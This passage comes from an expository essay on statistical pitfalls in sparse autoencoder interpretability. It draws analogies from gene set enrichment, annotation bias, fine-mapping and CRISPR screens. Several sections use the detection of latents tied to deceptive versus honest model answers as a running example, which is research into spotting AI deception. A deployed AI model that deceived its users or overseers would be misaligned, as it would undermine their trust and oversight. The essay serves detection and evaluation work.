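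Another experiment removed 50 well-labelled latents from one layer of Geneformer, one at a time. In the median case, the model's output changed 2.36 times as much for genes that matched the latent's label as for other genes. Part of this difference is probably automatic, because the label comes from the genes on which the latent is most active, and removing a latent has an effect only where it is active. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so the output changed about equally for both groups of genes, but that run used placeholder values instead of real expression data.

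The most demanding test concerned transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in cells, and checked whether the latents that responded were enriched for the suppressed factor's known targets. This was true for 3 of 48 factors. If each factor had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 2.4 would pass by chance. With an SAE trained on more varied cells, five factors passed, none of which were among the original three.

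Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. The results fit that conclusion, but the test may also have had little power. It used 20 cells per suppressed gene, and only 2.5 latents responded on average, so it had few chances to detect a factor's targets.

### Building sets of latents

All three studies use sets of genes to describe one latent at a time. For a language model, the more useful test would use sets of latents to describe the result of an experiment, such as a ranking of latents by how much they differ between honest and deceptive answers.

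Researchers would first need something like the catalogue that Subramanian and colleagues published with GSEA. It had 1,325 gene sets, which they had assembled in several ways. Three of these have a plausible equivalent:

| Gene set | Equivalent set of latents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in a known pathway | Latents whose labels describe one topic | Wrong or vague labels |
| Genes that responded to an earlier treatment | Latents that differed in an earlier experiment | Both experiments may share a confounder |
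| Genes with correlated expression | Latents that are often active together in general text | The latents may share only a format or a source |

Suppose a researcher thinks deceptive answers contain more expressions of uncertainty. Before the experiment, a language model could read all 32,768 feature labels and pick out those about doubt, hedging or probability. The labels should be based on text from outside the experiment, and nobody should change the set after seeing the ranking.

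Researchers would also have to rebuild the catalogue for every SAE, since no two dictionaries contain the same latents, but the description of a set can stay the same. If a second SAE has no close match for a latent about hedging, it may still have dozens of latents about uncertainty, and researchers can test whether those rise too. Similarly, Claye and colleagues found that two matching latents from SAEs trained on different data shared none of their ten most important genes, but the important genes came from the same family, which helps cells handle metals.

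### Ranking the latents and shuffling the documents

A natural way to rank latents is to take one value per document and divide each latent's difference between the groups by its standard error. Ranking by the raw difference would favour latents with large activations. The statistic should keep its sign, because a set is meant to detect changes in a consistent direction. However, if absorption makes a specific latent replace a general one, the specific latent rises while the general one falls, and the two can cancel in the set's average. A second test that ignores the sign may therefore be worth adding.

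The researcher can build the null model by shuffling the labels of the documents or templates and recalculating each set's score, which keeps the correlations between latents intact. Interpretability studies usually have enough text for this, while gene expression studies often have too few patients. Recording the highest score of any set in each shuffle, as in the diabetes study, also corrects for the number of sets tested.

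Correlation still limits how much a set can help. Suppose the set has 60 latents, each with a true difference of one standard error. The expected distance of their average from zero depends on the average correlation between their errors:

| Average correlation | Variance inflation factor | Expected result for the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.7 standard errors |
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
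| 0.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 |

Testing a set of latents helps most when they share a meaning but respond to different documents, because sixty latents that are all active on the same few answers provide little more evidence than one.

If the two collections of text differ in many ways, nearly every latent may differ slightly, and a self-contained test will then report nearly every set of latents. A competitive test is more informative here because it can show, for example, that latents about uncertainty changed more than others. A self-contained test is reasonable for a narrow comparison, such as the same answers with one sentence changed, because most latents should not change.

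Researchers comparing two versions of a model still need repeated fine-tuning runs when they use a set test, because a single run can change a whole set of latents together.

Researchers can also check how sensitive the method is, which is difficult with patients. They could take honest answers, have a language model add mild hedging to a tenth of them, and see whether the test detects the set of features about uncertainty. Lowering that share until the test fails would show the smallest share of hedged answers it can detect.

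### When one feature fills a set

Feature splitting is a particular problem for sets because it changes their size. Suppose 100 of 32,768 latents have labels about law, and a search returns the top 200 latents. We would expect about 0.6 legal latents on that list by chance. If the SAE has split one feature, such as the word "plaintiff", into eight near-identical latents, all eight may appear on the list, and the hypergeometric test will then give a p-value below one in a million. If the researcher first merges the eight into one, the overlap is a single latent and the p-value is about 0.4.

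Shuffling documents largely corrects the p-value, because the eight copies also move together in the shuffled data. But the set can still measure something narrower than its name suggests. If 40 of 50 latents in a set about law are variants of "plaintiff", the set's average mostly measures that word. Looking at the leading edge would reveal this.

Splitting also makes it hard to compare SAEs. A larger SAE may have 200 latents about law where a smaller one has 30, so the same difference in the text can produce very different scores. Dividing by the average score from the shuffles, as GSEA does, adjusts for the number of latents but not for which topics the SAE has split most finely.

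Grouping near-duplicate latents before testing would help here too. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) does something similar for models that analyse images of tissue, sorting each model's latents by direction into the same number of groups so that a model with more latents doesn't have more chances to match a given type of cell. For a language model, the number of groups should be small enough to bring near-duplicates together but large enough to keep unrelated features apart. Grouping by direction may still separate latents that are active on the same documents, so it makes sense to check the correlations between groups as well.

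## Annotation bias: well-studied genes and easily named features

A gene set test can find only functions that somebody has already recorded. If a disease changes 100 genes and nobody knows what 40 of them do, the enriched sets will describe the other 60. Well-studied genes also belong to more sets, so they have more chances to produce a finding. Biologists call this annotation bias. Searches through latents have the same weakness, because they depend on automated labels and some latents are much easier to label than others.

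### Unequal records

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured the inequality in the Gene Ontology with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If $n$ genes have at least one annotation (a recorded function) and gene $i$ has $x_i$ of them, the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient of annotations across genes is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations, and close to 1 if one gene has nearly all of them. For human genes, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from 32,259 to 185,276.

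This calculation leaves out genes with no annotations. The database covered 9,664 human genes in 2001 and 17,314 in 2017, out of roughly 20,700 that code for proteins. Counting the missing genes as zeros would give a coefficient of about 0.65 in 2001 and 0.56 in 2017. So more genes had annotations by 2017, but the annotations were spread less evenly among those genes. Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, found that by October 2024 TGFB1 had more than 1,000 terms, C6orf62 had two, and 611 protein-coding genes had none.

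Haynes and colleagues also asked whether researchers study the genes with the strongest evidence. They compared the number of papers linking a gene to a disease with expression data from 619 studies, which covered 104 conditions and over 41,000 patients. Among links with at least ten papers, the correlation between the number of papers and the strength of the expression evidence was −0.003. Only 19.5% of these links appeared in the expression data at an FDR of 5%.

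The other 80% could still be true, because a gene can affect a disease without its expression changing. Haynes and colleagues mention BRCA1 in breast cancer as a gene that researchers may have studied for other reasons. The 19.5% would also be easier to interpret alongside the share for randomly chosen genes. But the number of papers was just as unrelated to the p-values of genetic variants (correlation 0.017), and only weakly related to the number of annotations the gene already had (0.11).

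The likely cause is a feedback loop. An experiment produces a list of hundreds of genes, and an enrichment test sorts those with annotations into sets. Researchers choose genes from the significant sets for follow-up experiments, and the results add annotations to the same genes. The enrichment test leaves out genes without annotations, no matter how strong the evidence for them is.

### Predicting function from popularity

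Biologists often predict what a gene does from the genes it is associated with. If a protein mostly binds to proteins that repair DNA, it probably helps repair DNA too. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2011) showed that such predictions can score well without any information about which genes are associated.

They gave each gene $g$ a score that mostly reflects its number of recorded functions:

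$$M(g) = \sum_{S \ni g} \frac{1}{n_S\,(N - n_S)}$$

The sum is over all sets $S$ that contain the gene, $n_S$ is the number of genes in $S$, and $N$ is the total number of genes. They then used this one ranking to predict the members of 10,127 Gene Ontology sets. The average AUC, which is the probability that a random member of a set ranks above a random non-member, was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

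Gillis and Pavlidis point out that this result is circular, because the ranking comes from the same annotations it predicts. However, the ranking also predicted disease genes in a separate database, with an average AUC of 0.76 over 4,069 sets. For Alzheimer's disease the AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a machine-learning method that used a network of protein interactions. The two databases are not fully independent, since a link to a disease can prompt researchers to study a gene's functions. Some genes may also really do more than others. Still, the ranking was the same for every disease, so its success can't reflect anything specific to Alzheimer's.

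Popularity also affects predictions from real networks. In the protein network, ranking genes only by their number of partners gave an average AUC of 0.63 for Gene Ontology sets, while the full method reached 0.70. Gillis and Pavlidis therefore proposed a stricter null model, using random networks in which every gene keeps its number of partners. For genes involved in oxygen binding, the real network had an AUC of 0.67, with p < 0.001 against 1,000 random networks. For genes involved in interactions between species, the AUC was higher, at 0.78, but the evidence against the null model was weaker, with a p-value of about 0.035. Much of that higher AUC came from genes with many partners of every kind.

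### Choosing the background set

Over-representation analysis also needs a background set, which should contain all the genes that could have appeared on the list. Suppose an experiment finds 500 differentially expressed genes, and 15 of them belong to a set of 200. With all 20,000 human genes as the background, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{500 \times 200}{20{,}000} = 5$$

and 15 has a p-value of about 0.0002. But if the tissue expresses only 8,000 genes, including the whole set, the expected overlap is 500 × 200/8,000 = 12.5. The p-value is then about 0.27. If the tissue expressed only 80 genes of the set, the expected overlap would still be 5. The wrong background therefore does most damage for functions that are typical of the tissue, and those are also the results that look most plausible.

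*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) describes two published cases. In the first, researchers studying human muscle before and after bed rest ran about 40,000 tests without correcting for multiple testing, then compared the resulting genes with a commercial program's default background. The enriched sets concerned energy and protein metabolism, which muscle tissue would show in any case, but the researchers took them as support for their gene list. In the second, researchers found 657 genes whose expression correlated with DNA methylation in the livers of obese people. The enriched processes were ones that almost any list of liver genes would produce when compared with the whole genome.

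The measuring technology also adds bias. Without using any experimental data, Timmons and colleagues compared all the genes on one popular chip with the genome and found that genes linked to acetylation were over-represented (p < 7 × $10^{-51}$).

They give no corrected p-values for the muscle and liver studies, so some of the enrichment might survive a better background, but in their own work correction tended to weaken or remove the results. They recommend a background of genes that the experiment could measure reliably and found expressed. Choosing the cutoff still requires judgement. For fat cells, they found roughly twice as many detectable genes with one type of chip as in published sequencing data.

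### Long genes

Even among expressed genes, long ones are more likely to reach the list. A long RNA molecule breaks into more fragments than a short one, so the sequencer counts it more often. Suppose a short gene and a long gene both become 50% more active. The short gene's count rises from 20 to 30, and the long gene's from 200 to 300. If the only random error is in the counting, the short gene's increase is 1.4 standard errors (p = 0.16) and the long gene's is 4.5 (p = 0.000008). A set with many long genes can therefore seem enriched only because the test detects changes in long genes more easily.

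GOseq (Young et al., 2010) corrects for this. It fits a smooth curve for the probability that a gene of a given length is on the list. It then compares each gene set with random sets in which longer genes have a higher chance of being on the list, as the curve predicts. Suppose 5% of all genes are on the list, but the curve gives 12% for genes as long as those in a set of 100. The expected overlap is then 12 genes instead of 5. GOseq still treats genes as independent, so it doesn't correct for correlations between them.

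### When the database changes

An enrichment result can change when the gene set database is updated, even if the data stay the same. Suppose an old version of the database lists 50 genes for a pathway, and 6 of them are among 400 hits from a background of 10,000 genes. We would expect 2 by chance, and the p-value is about 0.014. A new version lists 120 genes for the pathway, and 8 of them are among the hits. We would now expect 4.8 by chance, and the p-value is about 0.11.

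Timmons and colleagues could not have repeated the muscle analysis exactly, because frequent updates change the program's default background. The choice of database matters too. Ryan and colleagues note that three widely used databases list 148, 312 and 135 genes for the Wnt signalling pathway but share only 73.

### Easily named latents

For latents, the automated labels serve as the catalogue. A language model has to describe each latent in a short phrase, which is easier for some latents than for others. *DECODE* (2026) points out that SAEs come with no correct descriptions to check the labels against.

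*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that are clearly wrong on close inspection, both from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labelled latents. One label described third-person singular verbs, but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The other described instructions for web development, but text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. These cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

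The labelling model's habits can also distort the catalogue. Puri, Jain and colleagues (*FADE*, 2025) warn that a model might label a latent for a concept in English text with the concept alone, but add the language when the text is in another one. A researcher who used the labels to collect language-specific latents would then miss most of the English ones.

Other latents may be recognizable but hard to name. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested recognition with a task that uses no labels. A person sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents and averaged 65%. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for only one in seven. People can therefore often recognize a latent's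 pattern from examples alone. To learn how many recognizable latents lack a good label, researchers would have to score labels for the same latents.

### One label, many latents

An accurate label can still fail to identify a specific latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents, and 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other. On average, knowing the label left as much uncertainty about which latent it referred to as a choice between about seven equally likely latents.

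This sample probably overstates the problem. The latents come from a project that studied how models handle subject-verb agreement, among other things, so labels about plural nouns were bound to be common. They also come from 18 layers of two models, so no single dictionary contains all 101. McCann expects automated labels to be worse, but did not test any.

McCann suggests testing labels on pairs of similar latents. A language model would read the label and compare a text that activates only the labelled latent with a text that activates only its neighbour. A label that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5. Another proposal, which would take less compute, is to divide a label's score by the number of latents that share it. This seems too harsh, because if an SAE splits one feature into ten near-identical latents, all ten should get the same label.

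Vague labels can also apply to many latents. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a latent that responded mainly to phrases such as "said in a statement". Its label began "Structural elements in discourse" and also mentioned prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers". The label scored 0.84 in a detection test, in which a language model reads the label and judges which texts activate the latent.

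### Why broad labels score well

Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of texts, all about dogs, and its label is "animals", which fits 2% of texts. A detection test might use 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. The label fits all of the first 50 and probably only one of the others, so the label scores about 99%. But in ordinary text, only one in 20 texts about animals activates the latent.

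*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scored well. It also warns that this problem grows as SAEs become larger and their latents more specific.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 scoring methods give a label a lower score when it becomes too broad and when it becomes too narrow. Only five methods passed both tests. One is the Jaccard index, which Méloux and colleagues used to measure overlap for circuits. Here it measures the overlap between the texts that fit the label and the texts that activate the unit. In the example above, "animals" would score 0.05.

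Using non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones can also make a detection test harder to pass. For the dog latent, these would be texts about cats and horses. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose such texts by similarity and found that they exposed overly broad labels.

Puri and colleagues scored labels for 1,000 randomly chosen latents on several measures. Clarity measures how well the latent's activation distinguishes ordinary text from texts that a language model wrote based on the label. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that fit the label activate the latent more than texts that don't. Purity measures whether strong activations are limited to texts that fit the label. All three scores have a maximum of 1.

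| Labels for Gemma Scope SAEs | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, about 16,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Keywords, about 16,000 latents | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| New labels, about 16,000 latents | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia, about 65,000 latents | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| New labels, about 65,000 latents | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The keywords came from simple word counting but did about as well as Neuronpedia's labels. Labels for the larger SAE scored lower on every measure, probably because its latents are more specific. For example, one latent responded to "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Puri and colleagues used their own scores to refine the prompts for the new labels, which may explain part of the improvement.

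### Scoring a label without reading it

Gillis and Pavlidis's popularity ranking has a close counterpart in the scoring of labels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored results for fuzzing, the test in which a language model judges whether marked tokens match a label. The program that built the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in texts that activated the latent and 3.6 in texts that didn't. A rule that only counted the marks was 96.9% accurate, while language models that read the labels were 83.8% accurate.

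That rule required a count of the tokens the program marked in the non-activating texts. A rule without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents in a preregistered test, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a smaller set of Gemma latents, the advantage was too uncertain to confirm.

The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut, since removing it did not change the level of scores from the one scorer Chen tested. Chen also found no proof that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.84, though well above 0.5, is below the 0.90 achieved by a rule that ignores the label. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score alongside every label score, and checking that the label score falls when labels are shuffled between latents. On natural text without the shortcuts, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations,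 compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled, so the labels did contain information about their latents.

Even such a check tests only whether the label fits the latent. Korznikov and colleagues found that labels can score well on partly random SAEs, so a good score doesn't show that the dictionary was fully learned.

### The choice of texts

A label also depends on the texts used to write and score it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents from each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew new examples from the same collection of text, the intraclass correlation of detection scores was 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Most of the variation in scores therefore came from which examples were drawn, not from lasting differences between latents.

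Averages were much steadier. On one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But on another test, which scores token-by-token predictions of activations, the ten best latents on one general collection of web text overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would explain. A researcher can use average scores to describe a set of labels, but shouldn't pick individual latents by their score on one small sample.

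Some differences between collections reflect real differences in what a latent responds to. A latent can respond to legal language in web text and to something else in computer code, much as a gene can have different functions in different tissues. A label based on only one of these kinds of text is then correct only for that kind.

### Frequent latents and missing ones

Activation frequency affects searches through latents much as gene length affects expression studies. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 documents of each type. One latent is active in 20% of the first type and 24% of the second, and another in 1.0% and 1.2%. Both frequencies are a fifth higher in the second type, but the difference is 2.2 standard errors for the frequent latent and 0.4 for the rare one. A list of significant latents will therefore be biased towards properties that are common in text, such as punctuation,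 tone and broad topics.

Frequent latents may be easier to label too. In an image model, *From What to How* (2025) found that components that were active more often tended to have a clearer meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested a different quality in a language model. They had GPT-4.1-mini write texts similar to those that activated a latent, and measured the share of new texts that also activated it. This share had almost no correlation with the latent's frequency (−0.06).

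That result excludes the rarest latents. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with a million, but only 2,061 had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and still responded when those examples were shortened. Of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, but these show that even a latent with a good label can miss many of the texts it should respond to.

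Other studies also filter before they score. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) labels only latents with at least 250 examples, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages its scores over latents that pass filters for activation and number of contexts. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding differences between language models, discards groups of text that cannot get a coherent label. These filters are sensible, since a label based on only a few examples is unreliable. But the average score describes the latents that were easiest to label, and a reader may assume it describes the whole dictionary.

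### Fixes and their limits

A search through latents needs a stated background, just like an enrichment test. Suppose a researcher compares honest and deceptive medical advice, and 12 of the top 200 latents have medical labels. If 600 of the SAE's 32,768 latents have such labels, only about 3.7 should appear by chance. But if only 8,000 latents are active on these texts, including 500 of the medical ones, the expected number is 12.5, so the result reflects the subject of the texts and not deception. A reasonable background would include every latent that is active in at least ten documents across both groups combined. The minimum of ten is arbitrary, so the researcher should check whether changing it changes the result.

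To account for frequency, researchers can compare each selected latent with others that are active about as often, or fit a curve as GOseq does. The frequencies should be measured on separate, general text, because if a latent is active more often because the answers are deceptive, matching on its frequency in those answers would hide the effect. Gene length doesn't have this problem, because a disease doesn't change it. Matching is also difficult for the most frequent latents, because few others are active as often.

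To test whether a result is specific, a researcher could run the same search on 50 unrelated pairs of text collections and count how often each kind of label reaches the top 200. If labels about formal language appear in 40 of the 50 searches, finding them again in a comparison of honest and deceptive answers means little. This baseline for label popularity is strict, like the null model of Gillis and Pavlidis, because deceptive answers may really be more formal and the baseline can't rule that out.

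Researchers should also publish the labels they used, with the date, the labelling model and its prompt, so that others can repeat the analysis, although this doesn't correct wrong labels. Puri and colleagues' scores show how much a new set of labels can differ from an old one. Relabelling only the top latents, as Jiang and colleagues did, improves the list that people read, but it makes a set test unfair because the selected latents then have better labels than the background. A fairer procedure would also relabel a matched sample of other latents, without telling the labelling model which ones were selected.

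Finally, researchers should report how many of the selected latents have no usable label. If 40% of the top 200 lack one, compared with only 15% of the background, the named latents probably leave out an important part of the difference. Haynes and colleagues give the example of PTK7, a gene that their group linked to lung cancer using expression data. At the time, biologists still classified its protein as an "orphan" receptor, meaning that they did not know which molecule activates it. A drug that targets the protein has since completed a first clinical trial. An unlabelled latent near the top of a list may deserve the same attention, and researchers can test what it does in the model before anyone names it.

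## From association to intervention

An unlabelled latent near the top of a list may really be more active on deceptive answers without contributing to the deception. The model may compute it and never use it, or the latent may respond to a false statement the model has already written. Valid p-values and balanced designs can't show whether the latent causes deception, because they show only whether the difference is real. Geneticists go further with fine-mapping, which narrows down the possible causes statistically, and perturbation experiments, which disrupt a gene to see what changes.

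### Genes that respond to disease

A gene that is more active in patients may cause the disease, respond to it, or share a cause with it. Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, estimated the size of each contribution with Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited variants as a natural experiment. Chance decides which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so carrying variants that raise body mass index (BMI) is a little like being randomly assigned a higher BMI. If BMI affects a gene's expression, these variants should affect the expression too, in proportion to their effect on BMI. The estimated effect of BMI on the gene is

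$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j}{\sum_j \beta_j^2}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the effect of variant $j$ on BMI and $\gamma_j$ is its effect on the gene's expression. To estimate the effect of the gene on BMI, the team used variants near the gene that change its expression.

Among genes whose expression in blood correlated with BMI above 0.1 in either direction, BMI's effect on the genes explained 17% of the correlation and the genes' effect on BMI explained 0%. The team attributes the other 83% to confounders. For triglycerides, a type of blood fat, the shares were 10%, 0% and 90%. The confounders' share is the remainder after subtracting the other two, so it also includes their errors. A gene that affects weight through the brain might also show no effect in blood. Even so, most of the expression differences that a blood study would find for these traits are probably not causes of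 them.

The gene MELK shows how serious this mistake can be. Several kinds of tumour express it strongly, and high expression predicts a poor outcome. Companies developed drugs against its protein, and one reached clinical trials. In *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity* (2018), Giuliano, Lin and colleagues used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene in breast cancer, colorectal cancer and melanoma cells. The cells still grew normally. Breast cancer cells without MELK formed tumours in 23 of 34 injections into mice, compared with 24 of 34 for cells with it. The drug in trials killed cells without MELK just as well, so it must act on something else.

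MELK's expression closely follows cell division, which explains why it predicts survival, as many random sets of genes do in breast cancer. Its role is still disputed. *The role of MELK in cancer*, a review, cites experiments in which breast cancer cells without MELK grew poorly when spread thinly, but Giuliano and colleagues did not see this effect.

### Fine-mapping

Disease doesn't change the DNA a person inherited, so genome-wide association studies avoid reverse causation. Their main difficulty is the correlation between neighbouring variants (linkage disequilibrium). In *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*, Wang and Huang (2022) explain that one causal variant can make hundreds or thousands of non-causal neighbours significant.

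The genetic variant with the smallest p-value may have no effect itself and only be correlated with variants that do. Wang and Huang simulated 300 people with two causal variants, each with a true effect of 10, and a third variant that had no effect but was correlated with both. When they tested each variant separately, they estimated effects of 5.8 and 5.3 for the causal variants and 7.8 for the third, which also had the smallest p-value.

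Fine-mapping estimates the probability that each variant is causal. If a region contains exactly one causal variant, and all variants are equally likely beforehand, this probability is

$$\text{PIP}_i = \frac{\text{BF}_i}{\sum_k \text{BF}_k}$$

PIP stands for posterior inclusion probability. The Bayes factor $\text{BF}_i$ is how much better the data fit a model in which variant $i$ is causal than one in which no variant is. Three variants with Bayes factors of 900, 80 and 20 have PIPs of 90%, 8% and 2%. Researchers report a credible set, the smallest group of variants whose PIPs add up to at least a chosen level. Here, the 95% credible set contains the first two variants.

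If several of a region's $n$ variants can be causal, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. Newer programs such as FINEMAP and SuSiE avoid checking them all. FINEMAP searches only the plausible combinations, while SuSiE estimates single effects one at a time and adds them up.

This narrows the search more in some regions than in others. *Fine-mapping and molecular characterisation of primary sclerosing cholangitis genetic risk loci* examined 19 signals for a liver disease and got credible sets of 1 to 62 variants. It traced only two regions to a single variant with more than 95% certainty.

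Researchers could calculate similar probabilities for correlated latents, but the method assumes that the true cause is among the candidates. If the dictionary lacks the feature that matters, the latents most correlated with it would get the probability instead. Fine-mapping also can't separate two variants that always occur together. Geneticists can sometimes get around this by studying another population in which the two are less correlated. Interpretability researchers can write texts that activate one latent but not the other, or edit the latents directly.

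### Disrupting one gene at a time

A pooled CRISPR screen tests thousands of genes in one flask of cells. As *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs* explains, each cell gets a short guide RNA that targets one gene and also serves as a barcode. Cells that lose a gene they need tend to disappear, and sequencing shows their barcodes becoming rarer. The leukaemia study *Dissecting the early steps of MLL induced leukaemogenic transformation* used 90,230 guides against 18,424 mouse genes and counted the barcodes after 6, 10 and 12 days.

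An older experiment in yeast directly compared the genes whose expression rises after DNA damage with the genes that help cells withstand it. In *Transcriptional response of Saccharomyces cerevisiae to DNA-damaging agents*, Birrell, Brown and colleagues (2002) exposed 4,627 strains, each missing one nonessential gene, to ionizing radiation, ultraviolet light, the cancer drug cisplatin and hydrogen peroxide, all of which damage DNA. For each treatment, they listed the 100 genes whose loss made the yeast most sensitive. They then gave ordinary yeast the same treatments and identified the genes that at least doubled their expression.

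The two lists overlapped no more than chance would predict. Half an hour after ionizing radiation, for example, expression had at least doubled in 689 genes. Twelve of these were among the 100 protective genes, compared with an expected 11. Over all 16 combinations of treatment and time, the overlaps added up to 56, compared with about 72 expected by chance. The sensitivity screen worked well, since its top 100 for ultraviolet light included 29 of 32 strains already known to be sensitive.

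Birrell and colleagues suggest that yeast has enough of the repair enzymes before any damage occurs. *Post-transcriptional regulation during stress*, a review, adds that some genes may protect a cell only in combination, so deleting one gene at a time would not reveal them.

Expression is sometimes a better guide to the effect of losing a gene. In *Regulatory and evolutionary adaptation of yeast to acute lethal ethanol stress*, expression rose when losing the gene was harmful and fell when losing it was helpful for about 85% of 754 genes. Researchers can't tell whether expression is a good guide in a given case without both measuring it and testing the effects of gene loss.

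### Two functions that fit the same data

Interpretability researchers often choose latents by association and then use them for steering or ablation. Guo and colleagues ask whether the first step can predict the result of the second. They call the quantity of interest the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ is an output such as the log-probability of a certain answer, and $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ is the rate at which the output changes with each activation. The attribution is therefore the average effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate.

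Guo and colleagues prove that statistics of observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine this effect. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ is zero on every prompt in the data. Consider two possible models:

$$F(x, y) = x, \qquad G(x, y) = x + 5y$$

$F$ and $G$ give the same output on every prompt, so every correlation, rank test and difference in means is the same for both. But adding 1 to $y$ leaves the output of $F$ unchanged and raises the output of $G$ by 5. If the 5 in $G$ were −5, the same change would lower the output. We therefore can't determine the size or direction of the effect from the data. The general proof applies the same idea to real activations by adding a term to the model's function that is zero wherever the data lie.

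The proof applies when the average edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed activations don't vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts per group. Eleven points can vary in at most ten independent directions, while one token's activation vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit therefore lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied.

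With enough varied prompts, the activations might cover every direction, and this proof would no longer apply. A simpler solution is to calculate the gradient, which researchers can do because they have the model's weights. One backward pass per prompt gives the first-order effect of editing any latent.

### Why a probe gets the effect wrong

Even when the data cover the right directions, association can give the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, a regression of the output on a latent's score, and use its slope to predict what an edit will do. They prove that the probe's prediction $\rho$ differs from the attribution $\alpha$ by exactly three terms:

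$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual is nonzero when the slope across prompts differs from the model's local sensitivity averaged over those prompts. Suppose a latent's activation is either 0 or 10, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the activation passes 5. The slope across prompts is 0.1, but the gradient at both 0 and 10 is zero, so a small edit to the activation doesn't change the output.

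The omitted-variable term arises when other activations are correlated with the latent's. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output, by 1 per unit. A probe on the first predicts that same effect, but editing the first alone changes nothing. Linkage disequilibrium causes the same problem in genetics. The correlated activations can also be at other tokens, since a probe may read only the final token while an ablation removes the latent everywhere in the prompt.

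The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output's gradient with respect to it is 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere. Ablating the latent then lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average gradient (0.5) predicts a drop of only 0.5. For steering with a fixed edit, the covariance is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

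### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four pairs of a language model and an SAE, using eleven tasks that included naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. One of their selection methods, FDFI, scores each latent's importance for predicting the output while accounting for correlations between latents. The latents it selected had already passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

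| Model | Selected latent-task pairs | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a single latent would raise or lower the output. The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only the final token. It predicted exactly zero for latents that were never active there, and a prediction of zero was scored as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the size of the effects overall.

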